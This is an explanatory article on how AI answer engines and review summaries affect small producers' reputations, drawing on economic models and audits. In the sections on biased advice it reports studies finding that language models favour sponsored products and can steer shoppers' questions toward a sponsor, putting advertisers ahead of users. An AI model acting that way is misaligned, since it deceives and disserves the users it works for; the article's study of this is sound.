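# AI answer engines as intermediaries in product reputation

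## How buyers judge products they cannot inspect

An answer engine is an online service that answers a question with a passage of text instead of a list of links. A language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, writes the passage, usually from web pages the service has just retrieved. Examples include ChatGPT with web search and Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries on many of its search results pages. People ask these services about kettles and hotels as well as history, and some online shops put similar summaries of customer reviews on their product pages. A buyer can now form a view of a product without reading a review or visiting the maker's site.

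Answer engines have become intermediaries between buyers and sellers, affecting which products buyers see or what they believe about them. Shopkeepers, guidebooks and review sites played this role before them. The change most affects small producers, the makers or sellers that buyers know mainly through a few online sources rather than a famous brand. How much a wrong or lopsided summary can harm such a firm depends on how buyers come to trust goods whose quality they cannot check before they pay.

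### Information asymmetry and its remedies

Economists call a hotel room an experience good because buyers learn how noisy it is at night only after paying, whereas they can measure a shelf beforehand. Online shopping makes even simple products harder to judge. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on Amazon's review summaries, points out that online shoppers cannot handle the product and so depend on the merchant's description and earlier buyers' reviews.

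Information asymmetry arises when a seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out its consequences using the example of used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In its numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car would be worth selling if both could see its quality, but only the owner can. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars that are worth *p* or less to them, so the cars on sale have an average quality of *p*/2. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects to get a car worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, and declines because this is less than the price.

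Lowering the price does not help. At a price of 1, the cars on offer average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to the buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of all cars better than 0.75 withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and the cars are now worth about 0.56 to the buyer. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less to the buyer than the price, so no car is sold.

If neither buyers nor sellers could see a car's quality, the market would work. The average car would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so if buyers had enough money, every car would sell, at an average gain of half a unit. The market fails because sellers know more than buyers. Total collapse also depends on the numbers Akerlof chose. Trade would survive if buyers valued quality at more than twice what owners did. But even without a total collapse, when buyers judge by an average, a seller who improves a product raises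 the average for everyone and keeps little of the reward.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying anything that carries the name. Chains work the same way. He observed that American chain restaurants were most often on highways between cities, where few customers were local; people who knew the area could usually find somewhere they liked better. He also noted that institutions that repair such markets tend to be large, and that power can concentrate in them.

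Reputation is the remedy most available to a small firm, because it ties the record of quality to one seller. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established eBay dealer sold matched pairs of batches of vintage postcards, one batch under his usual identity and the other under a new one, so that only the visible track record differed. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established identity, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

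### What reviews do to sales

Online reviews let any stranger read this kind of record. Their effect on sales is hard to measure, because a good book earns good reviews and would sell well without them. Chevalier and Mayzlin (2006), in *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales*, addressed this problem by following the same books on Amazon and Barnes & Noble's site. If a book's reviews improved on one site and its sales there then rose relative to the other, neither the book's quality nor its author's fame could explain the difference. Their sample began with 2,387 titles in May 2003, some chosen at random and others past bestsellers. They had no sales figures, so they used each site's public sales rankings.

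Better reviews at one shop went with higher relative sales there. In the researchers' example, a book has four five-star reviews at each shop and a sales rank of 500. Changing one of its Amazon reviews to one star would push it down to about rank 601. By their conversion from ranks to sales, it would sell about 20 fewer copies a week, a loss of roughly 13%. In most of their samples, a one-star review hurt sales more than a five-star review helped them. They thought this reasonable, since an author can post praise of his own book but cannot stop others from posting complaints.

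The example compares the two shops at a single date, which is the study's weaker method. Tracking changes over three months gave similar results. Over a full year, changes in Amazon's average ratings no longer had a clear effect, though the effect at Barnes & Noble persisted. Amazon had deleted reviews from many of the books in the meantime, which made the data harder to interpret. The study also cannot show whether reviews increase total book sales or only shift sales from one title to another.

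Chevalier and Mayzlin also found, as a minor result, that at equal star ratings, books with longer reviews on Amazon sold relatively less there. They doubted that length itself put people off. Longer reviews tend to be mixed, and customers seemed to be reading them and noticing the reservations. If so, both the wording of reviews and their star ratings affect sales, and a service that replaces the wording with a machine-written summary replaces part of what buyers acted on.

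### Independents, chains and newcomers

The economist Michael Luca estimated in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) that an extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%. He combined Yelp ratings with revenue records from the state of Washington. His data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Yelp rounds the average ratings it displays, so two restaurants with nearly equal averages can show different ratings if they fall on either side of a rounding threshold. Since reviewers rated these restaurants almost equally, a jump in revenue at the threshold must come from the displayed rating.

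Ratings affected revenue only at independent restaurants, and chains lost market share as Yelp spread. Luca concluded that reviews substitute for older forms of reputation. This fits Akerlof's account of chains, since a traveller who can look up the local diner has less need of a familiar chain.

*The Effects of Online Review Platforms on Restaurant Revenue*, a later study of Texas restaurants in *Management Science*, fits this closely. It reports that doubling review activity raised the revenue of a good independent restaurant by 5–19% and cut that of a poor one by a similar amount. The effect on chains was much smaller. Restaurants near highway exits, where Akerlof had found the chains, showed twice as strong an effect as others. The effect also faded as a restaurant aged and people learned about it in other ways.

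Hollenbeck (2018), in *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation*, matched tax records for 5,265 Texas hotels from 2000 to 2015 with 1.44 million reviews from TripAdvisor and Priceline. More reviews, longer reviews, a wider vocabulary and a review within the past month were each associated with higher revenue at independent hotels, but not at chain hotels. Busy hotels collect more reviews, so cause and effect could run the other way. Hollenbeck therefore compared each hotel with itself over time, relating its monthly revenue to the reviews it had accumulated by the previous month. He also used two rule changes at TripAdvisor, which began to require at least 100 characters per review in June 2009 and 200 in August 2012. These rules changed the amount of text for reasons unrelated to demand for rooms, and the result held.

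Over the same fifteen years, the extra revenue that chain hotels earned over otherwise identical independents fell from 31.8% to 19.3%, a drop of about two fifths. (Hollenbeck's abstract gives a decline of over 50%, which does not match these figures.) The advantage shrank most among low-quality hotels and in small or rural markets. Cheap independents gained the most from additional reviews but also lost the most from bad ones.

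One bad report should hurt a small producer more than a large one, because buyers have fewer other reports to average it with. Suppose a diner's opinion of a chain rests on the equivalent of a hundred past meals averaging four stars. One new one-star report, counted equally with the rest, lowers the average to 3.97. If the diner knows an independent restaurant only from three four-star reviews, the same report lowers its average to 3.25. The effect on real buyers is somewhat smaller, since Luca found that they respond less to a rating based on few reviews. This protects a little-known firm from early bad reviews but also makes early good ones less useful to it.

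Reviews can be an obstacle for a firm with no record. *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) models a market in which nobody, including the firm itself, knows at first whether a new firm is good. Firms pay to enter, each can serve only so many customers, and prices are fixed. When a platform publishes everything it learns, customers crowd towards the firms with the best ratings. Those firms then collect more reviews, which they hardly need, while newcomers wait for customers who could review them. As a result, some firms that would have turned out to be good never enter. In this model, consumers do better if the platform stops collecting reviews of a firm once its rating is high enough. A few mediocre firms keep ratings they do not deserve, but more firms enter and more customers are served.

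The argument depends heavily on fixed prices. When Vellodi let prices adjust to ratings, full publication became the best policy again. The result therefore applies better to markets such as free apps, or freelance platforms with heavily regulated prices, than to a potter or a guesthouse that can offer an opening discount. However, discounts can make ratings less informative. In *Harvesting Ratings*, a model of competition between an established firm and a newcomer, customers rate value for money, and readers cannot tell whether a high rating reflects quality or a low price. Low-quality newcomers can then earn high ratings by charging low prices, and good newcomers are again less likely to enter.

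### How an answer engine produces a reply

All of this evidence concerns reviews that buyers could read themselves, summarized by at most an average score. An answer engine adds several stages between the reviews and the buyer. Suppose a buyer asks Google whether a camping stove from a small workshop stays lit in wind.

Google's software decides whether to show an AI Overview. Google says one appears when it would add something to the ordinary results and there is high confidence in the quality of the answer, but the company does not publish the criteria. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States between March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. A stove buyer who types a full question is therefore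 far more likely to get a written answer than one who types the name of the stove.

In the next stage, retrieval, the system searches a stored index of the web and collects pages that seem relevant. It may find thousands for a famous brand, but for the workshop's stove it may find only the maker's own page, a shop listing, a blog post and a couple of forum threads, so each will supply a large share of the answer. Google describes the sources of its overviews as "top web results", yet Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A producer who checks that page may therefore not see all the sources used in the overview.

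Answer engines commonly split web pages into passages, because whole pages are usually too long and contain too much irrelevant text to give to a language model. They convert each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keep the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This can separate a statement from its context. A forum complaint that the stove blows out in a breeze would closely match the buyer's question, but the maker's reply later in the thread, about a redesigned burner, might match less closely and be left out.

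The language model then receives the question and the chosen passages and writes the answer one word fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. Google's overviews use a custom version of its Gemini language model, alongside its ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The passages influence the answer but do not fully determine it, because the model also draws on its training and can fill gaps with what is usually true of similar products.

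Finally, the system links each statement to pages that are supposed to support it, but Xu and colleagues could not find support in the cited pages for 11.0% of the claims they checked. The overview appears above the other results. Many readers may not realise that a machine wrote it, because they were running an ordinary search and did not set out to consult an AI system.

ChatGPT and similar chatbots differ in this last respect, because people open them on purpose and can ask follow-up questions. They can also answer without searching the web. The reply about the stove then comes only from what the model retained in training, which may be out of date and may include very little about a small workshop.

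### Review summaries and open-web answers

A review summary, the digest of customer reviews on a shop's or booking site's product page, draws on a much narrower set of sources. Amazon began testing one in the summer of 2023. It opens with "Customers say", continues with a paragraph on the points reviewers raise most often, and ends with a note that the text comes from customer reviews. A camera summary that Wang and colleagues used as test material gives verdicts on picture quality, autofocus, reliability, battery life and ease of use in a few sentences. When Amazon announced the feature, it said that the summaries use only reviews from verified purchases and that shoppers can tap an attribute such as "ease of use" to see the reviews that mention it.

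The shop has already filed each review under a product, so the software does not have to work out which stove a reviewer meant. When it draws on the open web, it must judge from names and context whether a page is about this workshop or another with a similar name. A wrong guess produces entity conflation, in which facts about one firm or product become attached to another. The open web also offers material that a shop's reviews leave out, such as independent tests, news reports and the maker's own specifications. A seller with few Amazon reviews may gain more from these sources, but the answer about that seller also depends more on which page the system happens to retrieve.

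The available figures give only a rough idea of how many shoppers use these summaries. Google reported in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people used AI Overviews, and Xu and colleagues say the number has grown since. That number covers searches on every subject, so it does not show how many of those people were choosing something to buy. For review summaries, the nearest figure is the nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings that Amazon received from 125 million customers in the year before it announced the feature, which does not measure how many people read the summaries.

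## The case that answer engines hold power over reputations without answering for it

Critics can accept that most of what answer engines produce is accurate and still object to the incentives behind it. Small producers have almost no say in what software from Google, OpenAI or Amazon generates about them, yet they suffer much of the harm when it is wrong. If errors also weaken the link between how good a product is and what strangers read about it, producers earn less from careful work. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this objection before answer engines existed, by studying certifiers, shopping malls and search engines.

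### Certifiers that profit from revealing little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, asked how much a certifier without competitors would choose to tell buyers about the products it examines. In a class of markets, such a certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

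The way the certifier gets paid explains this. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) sets out a general model that covers Lizzeri's case. The seller knows the quality and pays a flat fee. The certifier sets its fee and disclosure rule beforehand, and buyers draw correct conclusions from whatever they see, including a missing certificate.

Suppose a third of stoves are worth 20 euros to buyers, a third 60 and a third 100, and buyers assume any uncertified stove is worth 20. If the certifier publishes exact values and charges 40, only makers of the 60-euro and 100-euro stoves pay. The certifier earns about 27 per maker on average, the most it can earn from any flat fee. Now suppose it reveals only that it has examined a stove. Buyers will pay 60, the average value, for any examined stove, so every maker will pay up to 40 to have its stove examined,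 and the certifier earns 40 per maker. The maker of the best stove keeps 20 after the fee, compared with 60 when the certifier publishes exact values.

Like this certifier, Google's and OpenAI's systems collect far more information than a buyer sees and compress it. However, makers do not pay them for an assessment, and the flat fee makes vagueness profitable in the model. Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier who can vary the fee with the result earns just as much while revealing everything. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, and buyers can choose among several engines. The model therefore gives little reason to expect an answer engine to be deliberately vague, though it does show that an intermediary can prosper while buyers learn very little.

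Who requests the assessment also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that buyers suspect a seller who could have requested certification but did not. When buyers make the request instead, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, and the certifier gains by obstructing market transparency. Answer engines are closer to the second case, since the buyer asks the question and the maker of a good but obscure stove cannot request an examination.

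### Diverted searches and biased advice

Shopping malls often place the top of one escalator at the far end of the floor from the next, so that visitors walk past more shops. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models such diversion. In the model, an intermediary serves consumers who each prefer one of two stores but do not know which is which. The intermediary does know, earns money from every visit, and announces how often it will send people to their favourite store first. A consumer sent to the wrong store goes on to the right one, which produces an extra visit. But each visit takes effort, so some consumers stop using the intermediary if it diverts them.

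Suppose a visit is worth 0.8 to the consumer at the favourite store and 0.2 at the other, and the effort of a visit is spread evenly across consumers from 0 to 1. The intermediary earns 1 from each visit to the favourite store and 3 from each visit to the other. With accurate directions, 80 of every 100 consumers use the service and the intermediary earns 140. With directions no better than a coin toss, 60 use it and the intermediary earns 180. When effort is spread evenly, diversion raises the intermediary's earnings whenever the less-liked store brings in more per visit.

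Hagiu and Jullien classify Google as a "pure recommender", a service that consumers may ignore and that earns money only when they reach a store through it. In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (2013), they found that platforms that charge consumers for access have less reason to divert them. By that reasoning, a paid chatbot subscription should produce more faithful recommendations than a free version with advertisements.

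The model's account of revenue fits Google reasonably well, since advertisers pay for clicks, and Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that overviews left clicks on advertisements unchanged. But the model's consumers behave differently from people shopping for a stove. In the model, the two stores do not compete for the same purchase, so a diverted consumer still ends up at the favourite. Someone who needs one stove and buys the one recommended never reaches the small workshop, which loses the sale.

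The intermediary in this model must also make a public and credible promise about its accuracy. If consumers could not observe its accuracy, they could expect nothing better than a coin toss, because the intermediary would gain by secretly falling short of any higher standard. Companies do not publish figures on how often their answer engines name the product that best suits the person asking. Repeated use could replace the promise, but only if users can tell good advice from bad.

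Biased advice also changes how sellers behave. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) describes a market in which the intermediary owns one of two competing sellers. Some buyers know both offers, and the rest rely on the intermediary's advice. The intermediary can identify each buyer's better match, but it sends its own seller some of the buyers who are nearly indifferent between the two.

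When sellers compete on price, biased advice hurts buyers. Suppose 60% of buyers rely on the advice, the intermediary misdirects a quarter of them, production costs nothing, and the worst mismatch costs a buyer 10. Without bias, both sellers charge 10 and split the market. With bias, the favoured seller charges 11 and still serves 55% of buyers, while its rival cuts its price to 9 and loses 19% of its income. De Cornière and Taylor call this situation "conflict" because the favoured seller earns more per customer by offering them less.

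The opposite can happen when sellers compete mainly on quality, as free websites funded by advertising do. A larger audience makes it worthwhile for the favoured seller to improve its product, because it can spread the cost over more customers. Buyers may then gain overall, even though some are matched with a less suitable product. The unfavoured seller has fewer customers and invests less, so its product is worse. It also loses customers to bias when sellers compete on price, but it responds by lowering its price.

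The two situations also call for different remedies. If buyers don't know the advice is biased, the intermediary biases it as much as it can. Telling them reduces the bias when sellers compete on price, but can leave it at its maximum when they compete on quality. Requiring the intermediary to recommend both sellers equally often hurts buyers in both situations, because each seller is then sure of half the advised buyers and competes only for buyers who aren't advised. A legal duty to give objective advice helps buyers under price competition, and sometimes under quality competition. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes such a duty for chatbots, noting that they currently have none and could put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user's knowledge.

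Amazon comes closest to the model, because it sells its own products in the shop where it summarises reviews. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) also gives conditions under which a firm that recommends its own product to each customer will recommend some purchases that reduce welfare. Answer engines on the open web mostly have no stake in the products they describe, but advertising may give them one. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and that ChatGPT is most likely to show an advertisement when users ask for product recommendations.

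Researchers have shown that language models can favour sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced this bias in twelve models. A short instruction from the user removed it in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. Sponsorship could also influence which questions an assistant asks. A shopping assistant might ask how light a stove should be, because the sponsor's stove is light, but never ask about wind. The buyer might then answer truthfully and still get a poor match. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examined this possibility with simulated shoppers, so it cannot show how real buyers would fare.

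Both studies concern what a company could do, and some evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots behave better. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) examined commercial conversations and describes a general assistant that shows alternatives and tells customers when nothing meets their needs. The case against answer engines would be weak if it depended on their secretly serving advertisers, but even a company that favours nobody may have little reason to prevent errors about small producers.

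### Errors that cost the engine little

Buyers are more likely to discover an answer engine's undeserved praise than its undeserved criticism. Suppose an engine produces a false claim that the workshop's stove goes out in wind. The buyer chooses another stove, is happy with it and never learns of the mistake. The workshop loses a sale without knowing why, and the company behind the engine keeps its user. If the false claim had been that the stove stays lit in wind, the buyer would have discovered the error on the first windy evening and might have trusted the next answer less.

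A model by Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, shows how much depends on users noticing errors. Firms in the model sell machine-generated answers and can pay to check them. Users cannot see the checking, but they recognise a false answer when they receive one, and then they leave. Checking is worthwhile for the firm when

*c* ≤ *d*(*h*₀ − *h*)*V*

where *c* is the cost of checking an answer, *h*₀ is the error rate without checks, *h* is the rate with them, *V* is the value of the customer's future business, and *d* is the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with this one.

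If users notice only a fraction *n* of the errors, the right-hand side becomes *dn*(*h*₀ − *h*)*V*, which is zero when they notice none. With the parameters of Iyidogan and Ozkes's example, checking that costs 0.125 per answer cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. For this to be worthwhile, the firm needs a profit of about 0.19 per answer if users notice every error, and about 0.78 if they notice one in ten. A casual user in this market values a correct answer at 1.

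Iyidogan and Ozkes also find that firms check more when more of their users have a lot to lose from an error, as in law and medicine. Someone choosing a stove has little to lose, so the firm has less incentive to check, even when the stove's maker has much more at stake.

Experimental evidence suggests that shoppers miss errors in AI answers. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of sport utility vehicles by comparing cargo space with length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. When the tool's facts were right, its users decided faster and about as accurately as the others. For a Toyota in the last pair, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and users relied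 too heavily on the wrong figure.

In a second experiment, people spotted the errors substantially more often when doubtful figures were highlighted in colour. The experiment is better evidence of how readily people accept a plausible figure when nothing prompts them to check it than of how often current answer engines are wrong. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current engines can retrieve and cite web pages.

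Companies that run answer engines have reasons to care about accuracy, because they compete for users and journalists report their worst errors. General improvements in the software should help small producers too. But perhaps only the maker will notice a false statement about a small workshop's stove, while thousands of people may notice one about a famous phone. The maker can complain or sue, as firms have done in Munich and in the American Wolf River case, but cannot hurt the company that runs the engine by taking its business elsewhere.

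### Review sites compared with answer engines

Review sites also publish damaging falsehoods about small firms. They differ in what a firm can do about them.

| | Typical review site | Typical answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Each review appears under a name or pseudonym, with a date | Software combines several sources into one text, and links may cover only part of it |
| Reply | The owner can often post a response under the review | The answer has no space for the owner's response |
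| Stability | The text stays the same until someone edits or removes it | The next person to ask may receive different text |
| Dispute | The owner can report a particular review for breaking the site's rules | The owner can send feedback, but other readers see no sign that anyone disputes the statement |

Visible authorship lets readers discount a bad source. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) observe in *Coarse Grades* that the technology site CNET links its ratings to the consumer reviews behind them, while certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which award a pass or fail label, usually keep exact test results confidential. Answer engines fall in between. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, Google's Gemini chatbot attached links to specific passages, which made up 39% of the text in a typical answer. In OpenAI's developer version of ChatGPT, a search returned 37 pages on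 average, and the answer cited about three of them. The audit could not determine which of the other pages had influenced the answer.

ChatGPT's wording can make it less obvious that its answers have no author. Of its answers that named a product, 79% used the first person, with phrases such as "my pick", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Readers can look up a reviewer's other reviews and decide that the reviewer complains about everything, but they can't do this with "my pick" because no one with a review history wrote it.

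To test how stable the answers were, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each service 117 real shopping questions three times in September 2026, usually about two hours apart. For each pair of answers to the same question, they divided the number of products named in both by the number named in either. The average was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If each answer listed five products, two ChatGPT answers would typically share one or two products, and two AI Overviews answers would share about three.

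True agreement was somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. They also left out very specific questions, so the audit does not show how much answers about one named stove would vary. Still, a producer who checks an answer once cannot conclude that buyers see the same text, or tell how many people have seen any error in it.

A right of reply matters most when a complaint was once true but no longer is. On a review site, a workshop that has redesigned a faulty burner can say so directly beneath the old complaint, but an answer engine may retrieve the complaint without the reply.

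Review sites have faults too. Reviewers can lie behind pseudonyms, the sites judge the disputes, and an owner's angry reply can do more harm than the review. Changing answers can also help a producer, because a false sentence may disappear within hours, while a malicious review can stay up for years.

### The reward for honest quality

All of this affects whether a small producer profits from keeping quality up. Suppose a seller earns a margin *m* in each period and values next period's income at a fraction *d* of current income. In any period the seller can save *s* by cutting quality once, for instance by fitting a cheaper burner. Reviews or generated answers expose a cheat with probability *q* and wrongly discredit an honest seller with probability *f*. Either way, the seller loses all later margins.

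Let *V* be the value of staying honest, counting the current period. An honest seller earns *m* now and keeps the business with probability 1 − *f*, so *V* = *m* + *d*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives *V* = *m*/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)). A seller who cheats once and then returns to honesty gets *m* + *s* + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*. Honesty is at least as profitable when

*d*(*q* − *f*)*m* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)) ≥ *s*

This has the same form as Iyidogan and Ozkes's condition for checking answers. The seller, like the answer firm, takes care only if carelessness raises the chance of losing future business by enough. False condemnations weaken the seller's incentive to take care because they narrow the difference in treatment between honest and dishonest sellers and reduce the future income that an honest seller has to protect.

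The table below shows the largest saving the seller would turn down when *d* = 0.9 and *m* = 10. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any actual site or engine.

| Case | *q* | *f* | Largest temptation deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 45 |
| Fewer cheats exposed | 0.3 | 0 | 27 |
| Some honest sellers condemned | 0.5 | 0.05 | 27.9 |
| Both changes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 15.5 |

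At the starting point, where a cheat has a 50% chance of being caught, a seller stays honest as long as cheating would save no more than four and a half periods' margin. Wrongly condemning one honest seller in twenty each period weakens the incentive to stay honest nearly as much as lowering the chance of catching a cheat to 30%. With both changes, the limit falls to about one and a half periods' margin.

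The original limit of 45 assumes that reviews never condemn honest sellers, but fake and mistaken reviews do. If *f* is 0.05 under both systems, switching to an answer engine lowers the limit from 27.9 to 15.5, a smaller fall than from 45 to 15.5. An engine might also expose more cheats than reviews do, by bringing together complaints scattered across several sites. If it still condemned 5% of honest sellers, it would have to expose 77.5% of cheats to restore the limit to 45. The critic's conclusion therefore depends on the values of *q* and *f*, which the experiments and audits described here do not measure for small producers.

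Another strong assumption is that a bad verdict ruins the seller permanently. If the seller lost only one period's sales, the limit would be 4.5 at the starting point and about 2.2 with both changes. Honest sellers would be much safer (with both changes, their business would be worth about 96 instead of 69), but the threat would deter very little cheating. Answers that vary between requests may have some of this effect.

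Few sellers would lose every customer, either. If a condemned seller kept half of its later margins, every figure in the table would halve. A guesthouse with many returning guests would lose less from a false answer than a workshop that sells only to strangers online. It would also lose less from a true report of poor quality, so the threat of exposure gives it less reason to keep quality up.

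## The case that summaries help buyers and that errors should be corrected at their source

A false verdict can only drive away customers a seller would otherwise have had, and many small producers have few, because checking an unfamiliar product takes more effort than most buyers think it is worth. Defenders of answer engines start from this problem and argue that if summaries make checking easier, buyers will look at more products, including some they had never heard of. Amazon presented its review summaries as a way to judge "at a glance" whether a product is right for the shopper. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, applied similar reasoning to websites in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She argued that people who use AI Overviews search more and see more links, which gives sites more chances to attract visitors.

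### How cheaper inspection widens a search

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) set out the standard model of this kind of search. A buyer faces closed boxes, each holding a product of unknown value. The buyer pays to open each box, opens them one at a time, and keeps the best product found. Weitzman proved that one number per box, *z*, is enough to guide the search. A buyer who already had a product worth *z* would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. The buyer should open the box with the highest *z* first, and stop once the best product found is worth more than the *z* of every closed box.

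At *z*, the inspection cost *c* equals the expected gain from one more look. Only values above *z* add to the gain, because the buyer can ignore anything worse. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The next product then beats *z* with probability 1 − *z*, by an average of (1 − *z*)/2, so

*c* = (1 − *z*)²/2, which gives *z* = 1 − √(2*c*)

If inspecting a stove takes effort worth 0.08, the buyer stops at the first one worth at least 0.6. Four stoves in ten are that good, so the buyer inspects 2.5 on average. If a summary cuts that effort to 0.02, the buyer stops at the first stove worth at least 0.8 and inspects five on average. The average value of the stove bought rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and total effort falls from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the buyer inspects twice as many stoves. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a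 shift of this kind on the travel site Trip.com, from reading detailed reviews to exploring more hotels.

The effect can determine whether buyers consider an unknown producer at all. Suppose a buyer already knows a famous stove worth 0.7 to them. An unfamiliar stove has a 30% chance of being better, by 0.15 on average, so the expected gain from looking at it is 0.045. That justifies looking if the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.02, but not if it is equivalent to 0.08. Uncertainty even favours the newcomer in this model. If two products take the same effort to inspect and have the same average value, the buyer should inspect the riskier one first, because a bad result wastes only that effort.

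Easier inspection favors products that suit some people very well, so it does not help every small producer. A stove worth 0.7 to a buyer will sell if the buyer stops at 0.6, but not if they hold out for 0.8. In a related model, *Niche Products, Generic Products, and Consumer Search* (Larson 2011) found that firms have more reason to design niche products when buyers can hold out for a good match. This should help a workshop making stoves for winter climbers more than one making an ordinary stove in small numbers.

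An answer engine can also show buyers products that their usual shop does not stock. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, modelled a shopping platform that hosts two of three competing products. Without AI, buyers on the platform never find the third seller, so it sells nothing. In every case where they could work out the prices, that seller makes a profit once an AI assistant can search beyond the platform. However, the assistant in their model has complete information about every product's true quality and every buyer's tastes, while an engine that has found four pages about a stove has much less information.

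Browsing records suggest that people still look at other products after a chatbot recommends one. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their visits to twenty large online retailers. It looked at people who received an answer naming a specific product at a shop they had not visited in the past week. In the following day, 2.07 of every 100 such answers led to a view of the named product, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. Views of other products at the shop also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5.

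People who ask a chatbot about watches may already intend to shop for one, so the answers may not have caused the whole rise in visits. Iannelli and Ai checked for this by looking at equally busy moments with no answer. Visits did not rise at those moments, but Iannelli and Ai could not rule out that some people already intended to shop. They work for the company Scrunch AI and withheld the size of their panel as commercially sensitive. Their data cover only large retailers, so the extra browsing may have gone mostly to established brands.

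### Why the gain depends on accuracy

In Weitzman's model, opening a box reveals the product's true value, but a summary may not. Suppose a summary sometimes shows a random number between 0 and 1 instead of the true value, and the buyer believes every figure. The buyer still inspects five products and stops at an apparent value of 0.8, but a stove chosen on a false figure is worth 0.5 on average.

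| What the buyer relies on | Cost per look | Products inspected | Average value of the purchase | Value minus total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Summaries that are always right | 0.02 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Summaries right 90% of the time | 0.02 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Summaries right half the time | 0.02 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With these numbers, buyers benefit as long as summaries are right more than half the time. That threshold is fairly low, so a defender of summaries can admit that they are often wrong and still claim that they help buyers. But the table describes an average buyer. If false figures were mainly about obscure products, buyers as a group would barely be affected, while the makers of those products would bear most of the harm.

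In Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, the AI search tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. Accuracy on routine pairs was similar, at 95% with the tool and 92% with conventional search. On the pair with the misleading Toyota figure, accuracy was 47% with the tool and 93% without it. Both groups still rated their results as about equally reliable. Each choice involved only two cars, so the experiment could not show whether people would have used the saved time to look at a third.

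Even accurate advice can leave some buyers worse off. Guo and colleagues assume that people give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out in a comparison. In one case, a buyer on the platform sees an excellent product next to a poor one and buys the excellent one. The assistant, which ranks products correctly, instead shows the excellent product next to a fairly good one. The price gap looks large beside the smaller difference in quality, so the buyer switches to the fairly good product and loses more in quality than they save in money. This can happen even when the excellent product has become cheaper. Buyers as a group still gain in that case, and the maker of the fairly good product gains a customer from the comparison without improving anything.

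Real shoppers also don't always search the way Weitzman's model predicts. When all the shops look alike beforehand, the model predicts that people buy from the last one they visit unless they have visited them all. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest found that many people shopping for books online did not follow this pattern. The model's general prediction that people inspect more when inspection is easier is more reliable than any exact number it produces.

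### Who can correct an error most cheaply

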